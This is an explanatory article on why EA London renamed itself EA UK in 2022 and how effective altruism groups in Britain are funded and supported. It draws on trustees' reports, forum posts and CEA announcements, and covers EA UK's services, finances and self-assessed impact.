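# From EA London to EA UK: the 2022 change of name and support for effective altruism groups in Britain

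## Why did EA London become EA UK in 2022?

Effective altruism (EA) is a movement of people who use evidence and reasoning to look for ways to do the most good, mainly through their careers and donations. It developed in Oxford, where Giving What We Can, a community of donors, began in 2009. A careers charity, 80,000 Hours, followed in 2011. The Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA) started that same year as an umbrella for the two, and according to *About CEA*, its founders came up with the movement's name while setting it up. CEA now runs conferences and online forums and, by its own count, supports hundreds of local groups.

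Effective altruism groups are mainly local, university or national. A local group serves one city or region and includes people who are not students. University groups are run by students, mainly for other students. A national group serves people throughout one country. Oxford has both a university group, EA Oxford, whose members are mostly students, and a separate local group of professionals. Both appear in *EA Landscape in the UK*.

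EA London, a local group, changed its name to Effective Altruism UK (EA UK) in August 2022. The movement's directory of groups now lists *Effective Altruism United Kingdom* as "National", with London as its location. The staff stayed where they were and most of their work continued as before, but the website, newsletter and audience changed.

### A city group and its work

Sam Hilton, who became a policy adviser at the Treasury in 2013, started EA London in his spare time. *Effective Altruism London Landscape* (Nash and lynn, 2019) gives the year as 2012 and describes monthly socials with an occasional talk. The Effective Altruism Forum's entry *Effective Altruism UK (formerly EA London)* dates the launch to March 2012. Hilton's own papers point to a later start, and *Lessons from a full-time community builder* (Hilton, 2017) dates the first social to April 2013. The usual date is 2012, though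 Hilton wrote closer to the events.

For some years the group cost almost nothing to run. In *Effective Altruism London*, a February 2016 appeal for money, Hilton, writing as weeatquince (2016), estimated that he had spent roughly 200 hours on the group over the previous year. That time supported about six events a month and a network of around 1,000 people, which he called the largest EA community outside the universities in any city. CEA's outreach arm declined to pay for an organiser. Its staff had little capacity to manage new people and had not yet worked out what a paid local organiser would do. Londoners paid instead, after one donor, Kit Harris, offered to match what the others gave.

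Hilton worked full-time from June 2016 to June 2017 and turned the group into a charity in that time. He counted 900 people at 70 events and 12 new Giving What We Can pledges (promises to give away a tenth of one's income), but made no strong recommendation for or against paying full-time organisers in cities. He then returned to the civil service. In October 2017 Effective Altruism London (2017) asked supporters for £32,945 to pay two part-time staff through 2018: David Nash for three days a week and Holly Morgan, who had helped to found the group, for four. Effective Altruism London later reported that it had raised the full amount. From 2019 a CEA grant paid for Nash to work full-time, while Morgan left to study. Lynn Tan became co-director in 2022.

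The work changed more than the staffing did. In Hilton's paid year, about 80% of the time went into events and publicity. The plan for 2018 still tied success to London, with the number of repeat attendances at focused meetings in the city as Nash's core measure. It described face-to-face support as plausibly much more effective than online support at keeping people motivated, and gave this as the advantage of a local group.

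Nash later came to doubt that most of the value came from attendance. He and lynn described a strategy of helping people make better decisions about careers and donations through useful connections to other people, research or jobs. They guessed that 100 to 200 people in London came to events about once a month. Many more followed EA news, came once every year or two, or wanted help at a particular point in their career.

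The pandemic also encouraged the change. *Effective Altruism UK*, the Open Charities website's collection of the charity's annual reports, records that most events moved online in 2020–21. The trustees thought online events perhaps less engaging, but people could now join from outside London, and some joined from outside Britain. An organisation that mostly writes newsletters, introduces people to each other and talks to them about their careers has much less reason to keep London in its name than one that counts repeat attendances there.

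### Why Britain had no national group

In December 2022, four months after the new website and newsletter appeared, Nash published the case for the change on the movement's online forum, drawing mainly on the original proposal. Organisers in other countries tended to set up a national group, which then supported the local ones. Nash had to explain why Britain, where the movement had some of its earliest organisations, had no such body.

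His first explanation was that British groups arose wherever someone had time to run one, without any plan for where they should be, and that they grew early, before the idea of a national group had spread. EA London fits this account well. Hilton wrote in 2016 that the timing of his appeal depended closely on his own career decisions, and that without a paid organiser the group would probably shrink to little more than a monthly social.

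Nash's other explanation was that much of a national group's usual work was already done or unnecessary in Britain. In most countries, such a group has to build a platform for donating to the charities the movement recommends. In Britain, EA Funds, which collects and distributes donations, already provided one. CEA and other organisations gave further support, and English-language materials needed no translation.

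This explains why few people had felt the lack of a national group. It also leaves such a group with less to do. Without the donation platform and the translation, and with Nash having expressly ruled out supporting student groups and managing local ones, the work is mostly advice, information and introductions for working adults. That is a real service, but it is much less than "national organisation" suggests and close to what EA London was already doing for Londoners.

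### What a new name could do, and what it could not

One of Nash's arguments depends almost entirely on the name. He acknowledged that EA London could already help people elsewhere in the country, but thought they might not approach a group for a city they did not live in unless they felt they had permission. Someone in Leeds, for example, had no obvious reason to think that a London organiser wanted to hear from them. Nash gave no count of people who had held back, and it is hard to see how he could have, since by definition they never wrote. But changing the name required little more than a new website and masthead, so the argument does not need much evidence.

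Nash hoped that fewer people would drift out of the movement when they left a hub or moved between hubs. A national newsletter is an easy way to act on this, because it stays relevant to a Londoner who takes a job in Manchester. Hilton had seen the same problem in 2017, when he urged CEA to link groups in different places, for example by putting students in touch with a group in the city they moved to after graduating.

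It is unclear how many people are lost in this gap. Hilton had met a few who had been active at university, lapsed, and come back through EA London, but he wrote that the effect was hard to measure and that he had no good evidence for it. A name can help keep such people on a mailing list, but an organiser has to spend time introducing them to somebody in their new city.

Nash also had in mind people who would never be interested in local events, but who wanted to follow EA in Britain and occasionally talk through a donation or a career move. Experience in London supports his reasoning. If most interested people rarely attended a meetup even in London, which had many, the lack of meetups elsewhere was less of an obstacle than it looked. A national newsletter is enough for following EA, but talking through decisions requires staff.

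Nash also suggested that a national group might lead to more local ones, because people in the same town could find each other through it. A wider membership directory would help with that. But he had identified the decisive factor in the history of British groups as having a person with enough time to run one. Introductions might occasionally turn up such a person, but changing the name would not give anyone more time.

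The United Kingdom had 67 million people, and roughly 14% of them, some 9.4 million, lived in London, Oxford and Cambridge, the three places with paid organisers. About 57.6 million lived elsewhere. A new name does least about this part of the case, although it involves the most people. Nash concluded that people interested in EA in the rest of the country would have no group to turn to for support. This goes too far, because a place without a paid organiser may still have volunteers. Nash also gave an assurance that other local groups would go on dealing with CEA, which implies that such groups existed.

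The 57.6 million is also a count of residents, and only a tiny fraction of them will ever have heard of effective altruism. EA London had about 2,200 people on its mailing list in a city of some nine million, or one for every 4,100 residents. Applying that rate to the rest of the country gives a crude estimate of about 14,000 more people. That is probably much too high. EA London's organisers had noted in 2017 that the movement attracted ambitious young professionals, who are concentrated in London, and the city had already had years of events and advertising. The plausible audience was therefore in the thousands at most, which is still a large number for an organisation with a staff of one or two.

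Nash responded to the problem of distance by saying that much of the support did not have to happen in person. He listed one-to-one conversations, the newsletter, the directory and advice on projects. The claim is sound, and the charity had tested it during the pandemic. But these services differ greatly in how much extra work they take to offer to more people. A newsletter takes about as long to write for 10,000 readers as for 2,000, while each additional career conversation takes another hour, wherever the person lives. By the trustees' rough estimate, one-to-one coaching took 45% of staff and volunteer time in 2020–21, more than any other activity.

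The new name could make EA UK look open to the whole country and enlarge its readership at little expense, but giving people outside the hubs the personal advice that Londoners received would take more staff or leave less time for Londoners. The organisation had somewhat more capacity by then, as the Effective Altruism UK trustees reported one employee on the London work for the year to March 2022 and two for the year after. But Nash published no budget for the wider role, and he mentioned hiring only as something to consider if demand grew too large.

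### The risks Nash named

Nash acknowledged that if the organisation paid more attention to the country as a whole, people in London, Oxford and Cambridge might get less. He said that most things would stay the same and that events and support for Londoners would continue. But with a fixed number of hours, the more of its existing work EA UK continued, the less it could do for anyone new.

Nash also saw that the change could disappoint the people it was meant for. Someone in a town far from any hub might sign up to a national newsletter and find that nearly all the jobs and events in it were in London, Oxford or Cambridge. He hoped that contact with more people would reveal opportunities elsewhere, which EA UK could then share with everyone. Even if this worked, the newsletter would have to attract readers outside the hubs before it had much to offer them, and its national title would lead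 them to expect more from the first issue.

Demand might also exceed what the staff could provide. Nash treated this as a problem of being too successful, and said the organisation could scale back some projects or perhaps hire. This was the easiest risk to accept, because the organisers would notice it quickly and could respond. But scaling back projects would mean somebody lost a service, which was also the worry about London.

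The last risk was confusion over who speaks for the movement. Journalists interested in effective altruism in Britain might well write to an organisation called Effective Altruism UK, although CEA handled press enquiries. EA UK would forward these to CEA, but its name would still give an impression of authority. Hilton had faced a version of this problem in 2016, when he had to explain that EA London was separate from CEA despite the similar name.

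### A legal name older than the public one

In August 2022 the charity changed only its trading name, because its legal name was already Effective Altruism UK. That name heads the trustees' report for 2020–21, which the regulator received on 17 December 2021. In that report, the trustees explained that their London staff "work under the name Effective Altruism London". In the following year's report, they added that the staff had rebranded since the end of the financial year, meaning after March 2022.

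Effective Altruism UK was the charity's legal name long before the public change. The funding plan of 28 October 2017, nearly five years earlier, ends with a note that Effective Altruism London was a trading name of Effective Altruism UK, registered charity number 1170614. The Charity Commission's register entry, *Effective Altruism UK*, gives the charity's registration date as 7 December 2016. It lists "Effective Altruism London" only as a working name and gives no earlier legal name. This suggests that Hilton and his colleagues registered the charity as Effective Altruism UK from the start, although the first dated document to use the name is the October 2017 plan.

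Neither record gives their reason for choosing a national name for a London group. The name did suit some of the charity's later work. From August 2020 to June 2021 it employed someone in Sheffield to run Effective Altruism for Christians, a separate project mainly for Christians in the UK. It also passed donations from British donors on to organisations abroad, which is known as regranting. Its charitable objects, which include educating "people of all ages" about charitable giving, don't mention London.

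Official documents have been slow to reflect the charity's new public name. In 2026 the Charity Commission still listed its working name as Effective Altruism London and its area of operation as "Throughout London". In the report for 2024–25, under the heading "UK Community Building", the trustees still described this work as being "among Londoners".

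## Who supports city and university groups in Britain?

Nash's proposal left support for student groups to CEA, the grantmaker Open Philanthropy and the Global Challenges Project, which ran programmes for student organisers. Students could still come to EA UK with questions, but it would concentrate on professionals. EA UK did not take charge of Britain's other groups when it adopted a national name, and it was not meant to become a layer of management between CEA and the other local groups.

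For most British groups, the main source of support is CEA's Groups team, which advises and funds groups around the world. The team has changed what it offers several times since 2018, and other funders have started and stopped funding groups, so where a group should ask for help has depended on the year as well as on the kind of group.

### What the Groups team provided

CEA took on this role partly because other organisations gave it up. Groups could once also turn to the Local Effective Altruism Network and the Effective Altruism Foundation. Glass (2019), in *Update on CEA’s group support and EA Community Building Grants*, reported that both had moved away from supporting organisers directly, while CEA had increased its own support. Her team had three people, one of whom was the main contact for general support to every group. A survey of groups that summer drew nearly 200 responses.

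Any organiser, paid or unpaid, could get advice calls, online seminars, written guides, retreats and money for running costs. The team and David Nash also produced a monthly newsletter for organisers. Nash was therefore already doing some work for groups outside London three years before EA London changed its name, though as CEA's collaborator.

The team designed these services for people who ran a group or wanted to. People who only wanted to attend a group, but lived in a town without one, got much less from them.

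### Who pays for organisers

Community Building Grants (CBG), which the Groups team launched in 2018, pay organisers' salaries. According to the Centre for Effective Altruism's *EA Community Building Grants* (2019), grants typically ranged from $5,000 to $100,000, with an emphasis on groups that wanted to move from volunteers to full-time paid staff. Renewals that year paid for the equivalent of 1.6 full-time posts at EA Oxford and 1.5 at EA Cambridge. CEA was raising its standards for new applicants and expected to award them only $50,000 to $100,000 in total over the rest of 2019.

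The Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA) stopped taking new applications in August 2020 and then narrowed the programme. The EA Forum's *EA Community Building Grants* dates the announcement of the narrower programme to 12 May 2021. CEA named 16 cities and countries where it would pay for organisers, choosing those with the most people already heavily involved in EA. These included London, which already had a grant, and the city of Oxford, which did not. CEA also named 17 universities, mainly for their record of producing influential graduates. The British ones were Oxford, Cambridge and the London School of Economics (LSE).

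Every British entry was thus in London, Oxford or Cambridge, the three places Nash later identified as having paid organisers. CEA had funded the places where people already were. One commenter objected that large communities evidently had capable leaders, and that CEA's time would do more good in smaller ones. CEA replied that about half of its chosen places still had no paid organiser and it wanted to fill those posts first. It agreed that other cities might have just as much potential. In Britain, the reply holds for Oxford's city group, but it included no offer of support for Manchester or Leeds.

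From 2021, organisers of groups that CEA had not chosen, such as those in Leeds, had to apply to the EA Infrastructure Fund (EAIF) instead of CEA if they wanted a salary. The EAIF made its own decisions, though it would usually ask CEA's opinion of an applicant. Groups everywhere could still get other help, including advice calls, introductions to other organisers and money for running costs, so volunteers lost no support.

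### University groups change hands

The Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA) gave up its work with the chosen universities within a year. In April 2022, its *CEA is discontinuing its focus university programming* explained that the Groups team had tried to serve established university groups, new university groups, and city and national groups at once, and had done least well with the established university groups. In a CEA survey, full-time organisers at Oxford, Cambridge and Stanford rated the usefulness of its services at an average of 4.2 out of 7, compared with 5.1 for help from other organisations. CEA had split its own services into finer categories, which may have lowered its average, but it took the result as a reason to step back.

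It also worried that it seemed to "own" group support, and that this discouraged others from trying anything. Open Philanthropy took over the funding with a fellowship that paid student organisers at any university. That August the EA Infrastructure Fund (EAIF) also withdrew from most university group funding. *The EAIF is discontinuing most university group funding* cited the fund's shortage of staff as one reason, and noted that Open Philanthropy was accepting about 68% of applications from student groups, whereas the EAIF had accepted just under 85%. City and national groups could still apply to the EAIF.

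When EA London became EA UK, several organisations already supported student groups, so Nash had good grounds for leaving students out. Support remained divided in this way until the end of 2024. Rose (2024), in *Upcoming changes to Open Philanthropy's university group funding*, announced that Open Philanthropy would hand all funding for EA university groups back to CEA, which ran the mentoring and retreats and knew the organisers better. This put most support for these groups in one place again, which CEA had worried about in 2022.

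Part-time student organisers lost their pay in the process. A commenter on Rose's post quoted Open Philanthropy's rate for British undergraduates as £15 to £19 an hour. In Open Philanthropy's surveys, organisers said the money made them more motivated and led them to work longer hours, but that other students often thought badly of it. The Centre for Effective Altruism took on the two full-time university organisers and the groups' expenses, and said it would look into paying part-time organisers later. One student replied that her grant had been what mattered most in starting her group, and that she feared only well-off students would be able to run groups.

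The Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA) now supports student organisers mainly through mentoring. Its *Organizer Support Program (OSP)* describes a semester-long online course that includes at least three one-hour meetings with an experienced mentor, optional workshops, and help in planning the term. The course suits organisers who already know the movement's main ideas and intend to run an introductory fellowship, an eight-week series of readings and discussions. City and national organisers may also apply, and there is no stipend. According to CEA's job advertisement *Program Manager, Global Groups*, 223 organisers from 50 countries took part in 2025.

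Organisers apply separately for expenses. By default, the Centre for Effective Altruism's *Group Support Grants* offer small groups $400 to $1,500 a year and large groups up to $9,000, adjusted for the local cost of living. One organiser must first pass an interview of 20 to 25 minutes, which about three-quarters of active lead organisers pass. The money covers books, snacks, rooms and sometimes a retreat, but does not pay anyone for their time.

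### Arcadia Impact and the London universities

London's student groups have had their own supporter, Arcadia Impact, which began in 2022 as London EA Hub. Good Ventures' *London Effective Altruism Hub* entry records that Open Philanthropy recommended a $445,000 grant to it that November for a coworking space and for EA groups at Imperial College, University College London, King's College London and LSE. Arcadia Impact mentored the groups' organisers, ran retreats and other events, and encouraged the four groups to work together. It argued that the universities had more than 114,000 students between them but had never had as much steady organising as comparable universities elsewhere.

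This happened only three months after EA London became EA UK. A funder decided that London's students needed more help and paid a new organisation to provide it, although EA UK already had staff in the city. That fits the limits Nash had set. London's students therefore got a dedicated organisation, while students in Durham or Bristol relied on global programmes run by CEA and others.

Arcadia has since moved towards AI safety. Impact First, a non-profit that Arcadia supports, describes the student groups in a job advertisement as Arcadia's original focus and says newer work has increasingly defined the charity. In June 2025, *DavidNash's Quick takes* (Nash, 2025) still named Arcadia and CEA as the organisations looking after student groups.

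### Community Building Grants in 2026

Naomi N (2026) announced in *Transitioning the Community Building Grants Program* on 26 March that CEA would move the assessment of these grants from its Groups team to EA Funds later that year. Whoever ran the EAIF would most likely manage them, with a separate budget. By the time of the announcement, the Groups team had ended or handed over most of its other help for the organisers it paid. It had stopped its regular check-ins and was no longer writing new guides. The organisers had taken over the group calls and the Slack workspace, and an independent event was to replace their retreat.

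CEA wanted to spend its time on work it could repeat in many places. It had tried to write a standard handbook for paid groups but found that the best groups worked in different ways. It also thought that the large majority of the programme's benefit came from the funding. One commenter suspected that CEA was favouring what it could measure, since the encouragement that keeps a group leader going is hard to measure. The objection has some force, because Naomi N also wrote that a group's results depend heavily on how good its leader is, and expected that ending the support would make good leaders somewhat harder to recruit and keep.

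Existing recipients kept their funding, and CEA expected to judge them by the same standard. The programme remained closed to new applicants. Other city and national groups could still ask the EAIF for salaries and CEA for running costs. All groups kept the online resources, the newsletter and access to CEA's Community Health team, which helps with conflicts and other sensitive problems. In September 2026 the EA Forum entry still described the transfer as something CEA had begun.

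The 2026 recipients were eleven groups, among them EA Netherlands, EA Germany and EA NYC. Neither EA UK nor London was one of them.

### CEA as EA UK's funder

CEA had been paying for EA UK for years by then. In their report for 2024–25, the trustees of Effective Altruism UK (2025) dated the start of this funding to 1 January 2019. They wanted reserves of two to six months' spending but held £99,430, or about 18 months' worth, and explained that much of this was money CEA had paid in advance. (They date the balance to March 2024, when the accounts show only £46,626 in cash. The accounts show £106,036 a year later, so the date is probably a slip.)

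CEA supported most other British groups and also funded EA UK, which proposed dividing the work between them. CEA did not necessarily dictate the terms. EA UK is a separate charity whose trustees choose their own successors, and duplicating CEA's work would have made little sense whoever was paying. But EA UK was badly placed to compete with CEA if it thought CEA was doing something poorly, or to step in where CEA withdrew, because it would have needed CEA's agreement or another funder.

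The grant may also have kept EA UK's attention on London. In 2021 CEA listed both Germany and Berlin as places where it would pay for organisers, but for Britain it listed only cities. Its later job advertisement, *CEA is hiring a Community Building Grants Associate*, described a programme that spent more than $2.5 million a year in 14 places, including the Netherlands, Australia and "London". If CEA saw its grant as paying for a London organiser, EA UK had little financial reason to have that organiser spend much time on the rest of the country.

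The division of work also meant that neither CEA nor EA UK was responsible for finding someone in a large city without a group and persuading them to start one. CEA helped people who were already running groups, while EA UK helped individuals, most of them in London, and had promised not to manage groups elsewhere. CEA's narrower list in 2021 made it less likely that anyone would be paid to recruit new organisers.

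Relying on CEA for so much has practical risks too. CEA paused its payments to groups in June and July 2025, and its *Group Support Grants are back* announced that they would resume on 11 August. Few British student groups are busy in those months, so the pause probably did little harm in Britain. But the EAIF, which CEA had once asked to fund the groups it could not, was by then part of CEA as well. CEA's *Building sustainable momentum* reports that EA Funds joined CEA on 1 July 2025.

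### Three illustrations

The people in these examples are imaginary, but the help described was on offer in late 2022 and in 2026.

A student starting a group in Durham in 2022 would have gone first to the University Group Accelerator Program run by the Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA). According to CEA's *Applications open*, the programme offered the main organisers of new groups a stipend, regular meetings with a mentor, training, and materials for a first seminar. Open Philanthropy could also have paid for the student's time and the group's costs, and the Global Challenges Project was another source of advice. Durham had been missing from CEA's 2021 list of universities, but neither funding programme was limited to those on the list. The student could also have asked EA UK, perhaps for an introduction to a graduate working in the right field.

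In 2026 the student would apply to CEA for a mentor and, separately, for money for rooms and books. No one would pay the student for their time. Arcadia worked with student groups only in London. Durham had a student group by 2024, according to *EA Landscape in the UK*, so a newcomer might well be joining or reviving a group. CEA also mentors existing groups.

When EA UK changed its name in 2022, it had in mind people like a professional in Leeds with no group nearby. That person could have read EA UK's newsletter, looked for neighbours in its directory and booked a call about their career or donations. They could also have met people through CEA's online reading groups. If they had decided to start a group themselves, CEA's Groups team would have advised them as an organiser and paid for the room.

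Little of that had changed by 2026. EA UK had a new director, Gergő Gáspár, who invited people to write to him about its strategy, according to Effective Altruism UK's *Announcing the new Director of EA UK*. CEA's mentoring was open to city groups, but it expected organisers to run a fellowship. That is a lot to ask of someone with a full-time job who mainly wants to meet a few people. Of the three, this person depends most on EA UK, and on how much time its staff have for people outside London.

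In 2022, where a city organiser could apply for a salary depended on the city. Organisers in London or Oxford could apply to CEA's Community Building Grants, while one in Manchester would have applied to the EAIF. EA UK could have offered advice, but it had no programme for paying other groups' organisers.

By 2026, Community Building Grants were open only to existing recipients, so a new applicant in any of these cities had to apply to the EAIF. The EAIF was in what CEA called "maintenance mode" until it found a full-time chair, and CEA was still recruiting a head for it in April. CEA could also provide a mentor and running costs, but an organiser whom the EAIF turned down would have had to seek a salary outside CEA, perhaps from local donors, as Hilton did in London in 2016.

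## What did EA UK provide, and how far did it reach beyond London?

People outside London could use most of EA UK's services without travelling. The organisation sent a monthly newsletter, ran a Slack workspace (a set of online chat channels) and a website with two directories, and held one-to-one conversations. From December 2022 it also kept a written guide to effective altruism in Britain. EA UK counted conversations and attendances in its annual reports but did not record where anyone lived, so it is hard to establish how many people outside London used these services.

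### The shared resources

The newsletter announced events, linked to articles on giving and careers, and advertised jobs and volunteering. According to the trustees' reports filed with the Charity Commission, the vacancies were in global health, animal welfare, "clean meat" (meat grown from cells) and reducing global catastrophic risks. The articles were as useful in Leeds as in London, but the jobs were probably less useful outside London, as Nash had warned, though some people at EA organisations worked remotely.

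Nash reported in his overview of EA in London that about half of the 2,200 people on the mailing list opened the newsletter each month. According to its Effective Altruism Forum entry, the overview dates from May 2019 and was updated in 2021, so these figures predate the change of name. The trustees gave no newer figure in their annual reports.

The website had a directory of resources and another of members. Around 2021 the members' directory listed just over 150 people who were happy for strangers to contact them. With so few names across the country, many of them presumably Londoners, someone in Leeds might not find anyone nearby. They had a better chance of finding someone in their own profession, where distance matters less.

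The Slack workspace was already called "EA UK" while the organisation was still EA London. It had more than 530 members and was busier than EA London's Facebook group, which had 2,900. The organisers later recommended that newcomers join a WhatsApp community for London.

One-to-ones were usually about careers or learning more about effective altruism. People could ask to speak to an organiser or another member of the community. In June 2025, Patrick Gruban wrote in a comment on a post by Nash that he understood EA UK held these conversations remotely. If so, someone in Leeds could have the same conversation as someone in London, though organisers who had spent years in London could probably introduce the Londoner to more people.

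The guide, *EA Landscape in the UK*, was for visitors and people new to the country. Nash and lynn updated it until August 2024, and that October Gemma (2024), in *EA in the UK*, still called it EA UK's most recent overview. Most of it is about London, where Nash and lynn estimated that 200 to 300 people worked for EA-related organisations. It lists groups for people in finance, technology, medicine and politics, meetups for football, board games, stitching and climbing, and shared offices in London, Oxford and Cambridge. For readers elsewhere, it has a few lines on city groups, lists student groups and mentions a centre in Blackpool.

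EA UK also helped the volunteers who ran London's specialist groups by publicising their events, advising on plans and covering overheads. The trustees described these groups as being in London, so volunteers elsewhere were not clearly eligible for this help.

The trustees roughly estimated that one-to-ones took 30% of staff and volunteer time and communications 15%, so nearly half went to services that could be provided remotely. Events and help for the London groups took 30%, and background research, planning and administration took the rest.

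### From introductions to careers and donations

Effective Altruism UK described how these services were meant to do good in what it called a rough theory of change, written mainly to help it evaluate its impact. In this theory, EA UK connects people interested in effective altruism with other people, ideas and resources, which makes them more likely to find and choose careers and donations that do more good.

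The document lists the assumptions behind each step. Career conversations have to improve people's priorities, and the newsletter has to make readers aware of jobs, events and places to donate. New contacts and ideas then have to change what people do. EA UK also assumed that a stronger sense of community would keep people donating and make them more willing to help each other.

The last assumption is that people who choose a career or charity they believe is better do more good. EA UK could not test this by talking to its members, because it depends on whether the movement is right about which careers and charities are best.

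Whether contact led to action is easier to check, though still difficult, because someone who takes a job after a one-to-one might have found it anyway through 80,000 Hours or a friend. EA UK planned to ask people who had changed jobs whether it had played a part, and to ask employers whether it had influenced their hiring. It also considered following up one-to-ones after three months and again after a year, running a survey at the end of each year, and using donation data from Giving What We Can.

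The theory of change names people in the UK as the immediate beneficiaries, and little in it requires them to live in London. But the list of data to collect does not include where people lived. Even if EA UK had carried out the whole plan, it could have learned that its advice worked without learning whether people outside London had received it.

### Conversations and events

Effective Altruism UK reported more than 450 one-to-ones and more than 100 events with over 1,250 attendees in 2022–23, its first year under the new name. In 2023–24, it reported 426 one-to-ones and 31 events with 611 attendees. One-to-ones had fallen slightly, events by about two-thirds and attendance by about half.

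The fall in events may partly reflect a change in what was counted. Both totals cover events that the staff "organised or supported", and a small change in what counted as support could add dozens of volunteer meetups to the total or remove them. Average attendance rose from about 12 to about 20, which would fit either fewer small meetups or a decision to stop counting them.

The 1,250 attendees probably include people counted more than once, since a hundred of the monthly regulars Nash had described in London would account for 1,200 attendances in a year. The one-to-ones may also include repeat conversations. With two employees, 426 a year is between four and five a week each, a substantial part of the job.

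For 2024–25 the trustees gave no counts. Under the heading for achievements, they wrote only that EA UK had provided coaching and organised events.

### Money spent and money passed on

EA UK's accounts make it look larger than it was, because it passed some of its income on to other projects. A British charity can reclaim tax on donations under a scheme called Gift Aid, so projects without their own British charity could ask their donors to give through EA UK. In 2022–23, donors had earmarked £147,985 of the charity's £252,548 income for particular recipients. The trustees estimated that handling these donations took under 5% of staff and volunteer time.

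The recipients included One for the World, which asks people to give at least 1% of their income, and SoGive, which researches charities and advises donors. Three grants to individuals over two years totalled about £100,000. In 2024–25 the charity also paid £9,294 in bills for the EA Good Governance Project, which had no bank account of its own.

| Year to 31 March | Income | Total spending | Grants and payments for other projects | Remaining spending |
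|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020–21 | £52,757 | £69,371 | £10,695 | £58,676 |
| 2021–22 | £114,370 | £131,401 | £80,562 | £50,839 |
| 2022–23 | £252,548 | £239,966 | £145,686 | £94,280 |
| 2023–24 | £140,984 | £138,780 | £29,800 | £108,980 |
| 2024–25 | £136,491 | £77,081 | £12,294 | £64,787 |

The remainder is close to what EA UK spent on its own work, except in the first two years, when it also includes the charity's project for Christians. (The 2022–23 accounts give total spending for 2021–22 as £132,815, which would raise the remainder by about £1,400.)

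Total spending fell by 42% in 2023–24, but spending on EA UK's own work rose by about 16%. Almost all of the spending on that work went on staff time. In 2022–23 staff cost £87,687 and events cost £3,105, or about £30 for each event the charity counted. If one-to-ones took 30% of the budget as well as 30% of the time, each cost roughly £60 in 2022–23 and £80 the year after.

The organisation's own spending then fell by about 40% in 2024–25, although the trustees still reported two employees. The trustees did not explain the fall, and without activity counts there is no way to tell whether the staff advised fewer people. Income stayed high partly because the Centre for Effective Altruism had paid in advance for later periods.

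### EA UK's estimates of its own impact

The charity twice estimated the value of its work. In February 2021 it assessed the calendar years 2019 and 2020 by estimating what EA London had added for each of the people who had benefited most. It estimated benefits of about £135,000 from £72,000 of spending, or 1.9 times the cost. The trustees said such an analysis would always involve significant uncertainty, but they believed they had estimated the benefits conservatively. They had "relative confidence" that the benefits exceeded the costs, and decided to continue.

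The charity never published the analysis, even in summary, because it contained personal and sometimes sensitive information. That was reasonable, since people had confided in a careers adviser, but it means outsiders can't check how the charity calculated the value of a career change in pounds, or whether one or two large donors accounted for most of the total.

For 2022–23, EA UK estimated benefits of £160,343.75 on spending of £93,320.28, a multiple of 1.7. It called this a counterfactual multiplier, meaning it tried to count only benefits that would not have occurred without its work. Although it gave the figures to the penny, the trustees described the estimates as subjective, with significant uncertainties and many built-in assumptions.

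Neither estimate leaves much room for error. If the true benefits in 2022–23 were 42% lower than EA UK estimated, they would only have equalled the cost. An error of that size is easy to make when the estimate depends mainly on how far a conversation influenced somebody's career. The charity was also judging its own work, with its future partly at stake in 2021. Even a multiple above one does not show that this was the best use of the money, since a funder could have paid for something else that also returned more than it cost.

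The trustees offered no estimate for 2023–24 or 2024–25. They also did not divide the earlier totals between Londoners and everyone else, so the figures cannot show whether advising people across the country was worth more or less than advising people in London.

### Who used the services outside London?

The trustees continued to describe a London organisation after the change of name. In every report from 2022–23 to 2024–25, they wrote that the staff worked "among Londoners" and that the community they supported was "primarily in London". The estimated split of staff time in each of these years was also the same as in 2021–22, the last year under the old name. The charity's register entry also reads "Throughout London".

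But much of this text was carried over from one year to the next. The reports for 2021–22, 2022–23 and 2023–24 each give their own year as the start of the charity's relationship with SoGive. The reported share of time spent on community events stayed at 20% even when the number of events fell by two-thirds. The unchanged percentages are therefore poor evidence that the staff's work stayed the same.

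"Among Londoners" is slightly better evidence, because somebody revised the report for 2024–25. They changed "Effective Altruism London" to "Effective Altruism UK" in passages about events and the newsletter, but left "among Londoners" as it was. They may just have done a quick search for the old name, though, and missed the phrase.

EA UK's other descriptions of itself also point mostly to London. In the introduction to a members' survey, it called itself "a local EA group" and explained that it did not manage other city or student groups. The board's June 2025 job advertisement, *EA UK is hiring a new director*, cited the organisation's nine years' experience of community building in London. The Foresight Institute's short biography, *David Nash*, mentions that he helped make London the movement's largest hub and advised more than 1,000 professionals, but it names no other British city.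 The exception is the theory of change, which describes whom EA UK meant to help.

EA UK's events are the service least likely to have reached far beyond London. The movement's directory, *Effective Altruism United Kingdom*, lists 33 past events. The first two listed were in London, in Bethnal Green and on Kilburn Lane. Two events prove little about the other 31, but EA UK had promised to keep supporting Londoners, and its staff lived in London.

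None of the five annual reports contains a count of where newsletter subscribers and one-to-one callers lived, which would be the best evidence of reach beyond London. The trustees recorded that people outside London joined online events during the pandemic, when the organisation was still called EA London, but they gave no number.

Some people outside London probably used EA UK, since the newsletter was free and the conversations did not require travel. But the number of conversations limits how many people it could have advised. If half of the 426 one-to-ones in 2023–24 had been with people outside London, which is probably generous, that would have been about four a week for the rest of the country, including Oxford and Cambridge. The newsletter could have reached many more people, but it is a much weaker form of support.

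### Groups outside the three cities

In the guide, Nash wrote that there were few active city or regional groups outside London, Oxford and Cambridge. People had tried to start groups in other cities in recent years, but these tended not to get "much uptake". He asked readers to tell him about any he had missed, and no commenter named one.

Nash suggested in *EA London rebranding to EA UK* (2022) that a national group might lead to more local ones. His guide, written two years after the name change, contained no sign that this had happened. But two years is a short time, and he did not say which cities had tried or how long they had kept going.

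Low uptake could mean that too few people in those cities were interested, in which case EA UK could usefully offer little more than a national newsletter and remote advice. It could also mean that volunteer organisers ran out of time before their groups were established, which would fit Nash's view that British groups depended on someone being free to run them. In that case, the cities needed organisers, and EA UK did not pay for any.

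Student groups were more widespread. The guide lists relatively active ones at Bristol, Durham, Edinburgh, Liverpool, Manchester, St Andrews, Sussex and Warwick, as well as those in London, Oxford and Cambridge. Nash warned that the most active groups varied from year to year. The list includes none in Wales, Northern Ireland, Leeds, Birmingham or Glasgow.

Working adults had fewer options. Edinburgh's student group was open to non-students, and Blackpool had the Centre for Enabling EA Learning and Research, formerly the EA Hotel, which had about 15 to 25 people.

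People anywhere in Britain could also use projects organised around a subject. When Gemma asked forum users in October 2024 for projects serving mainly people in the UK, the suggestions included Impactful Government Careers, which supports people in and around the civil service; Tyve, which arranges donations through payroll; and UK Voters for Animals. A civil servant in Leeds could therefore get specialist help without a local group or EA UK, but could not easily find a regular meeting with other people in their own city.

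## Was a national organisation still needed?

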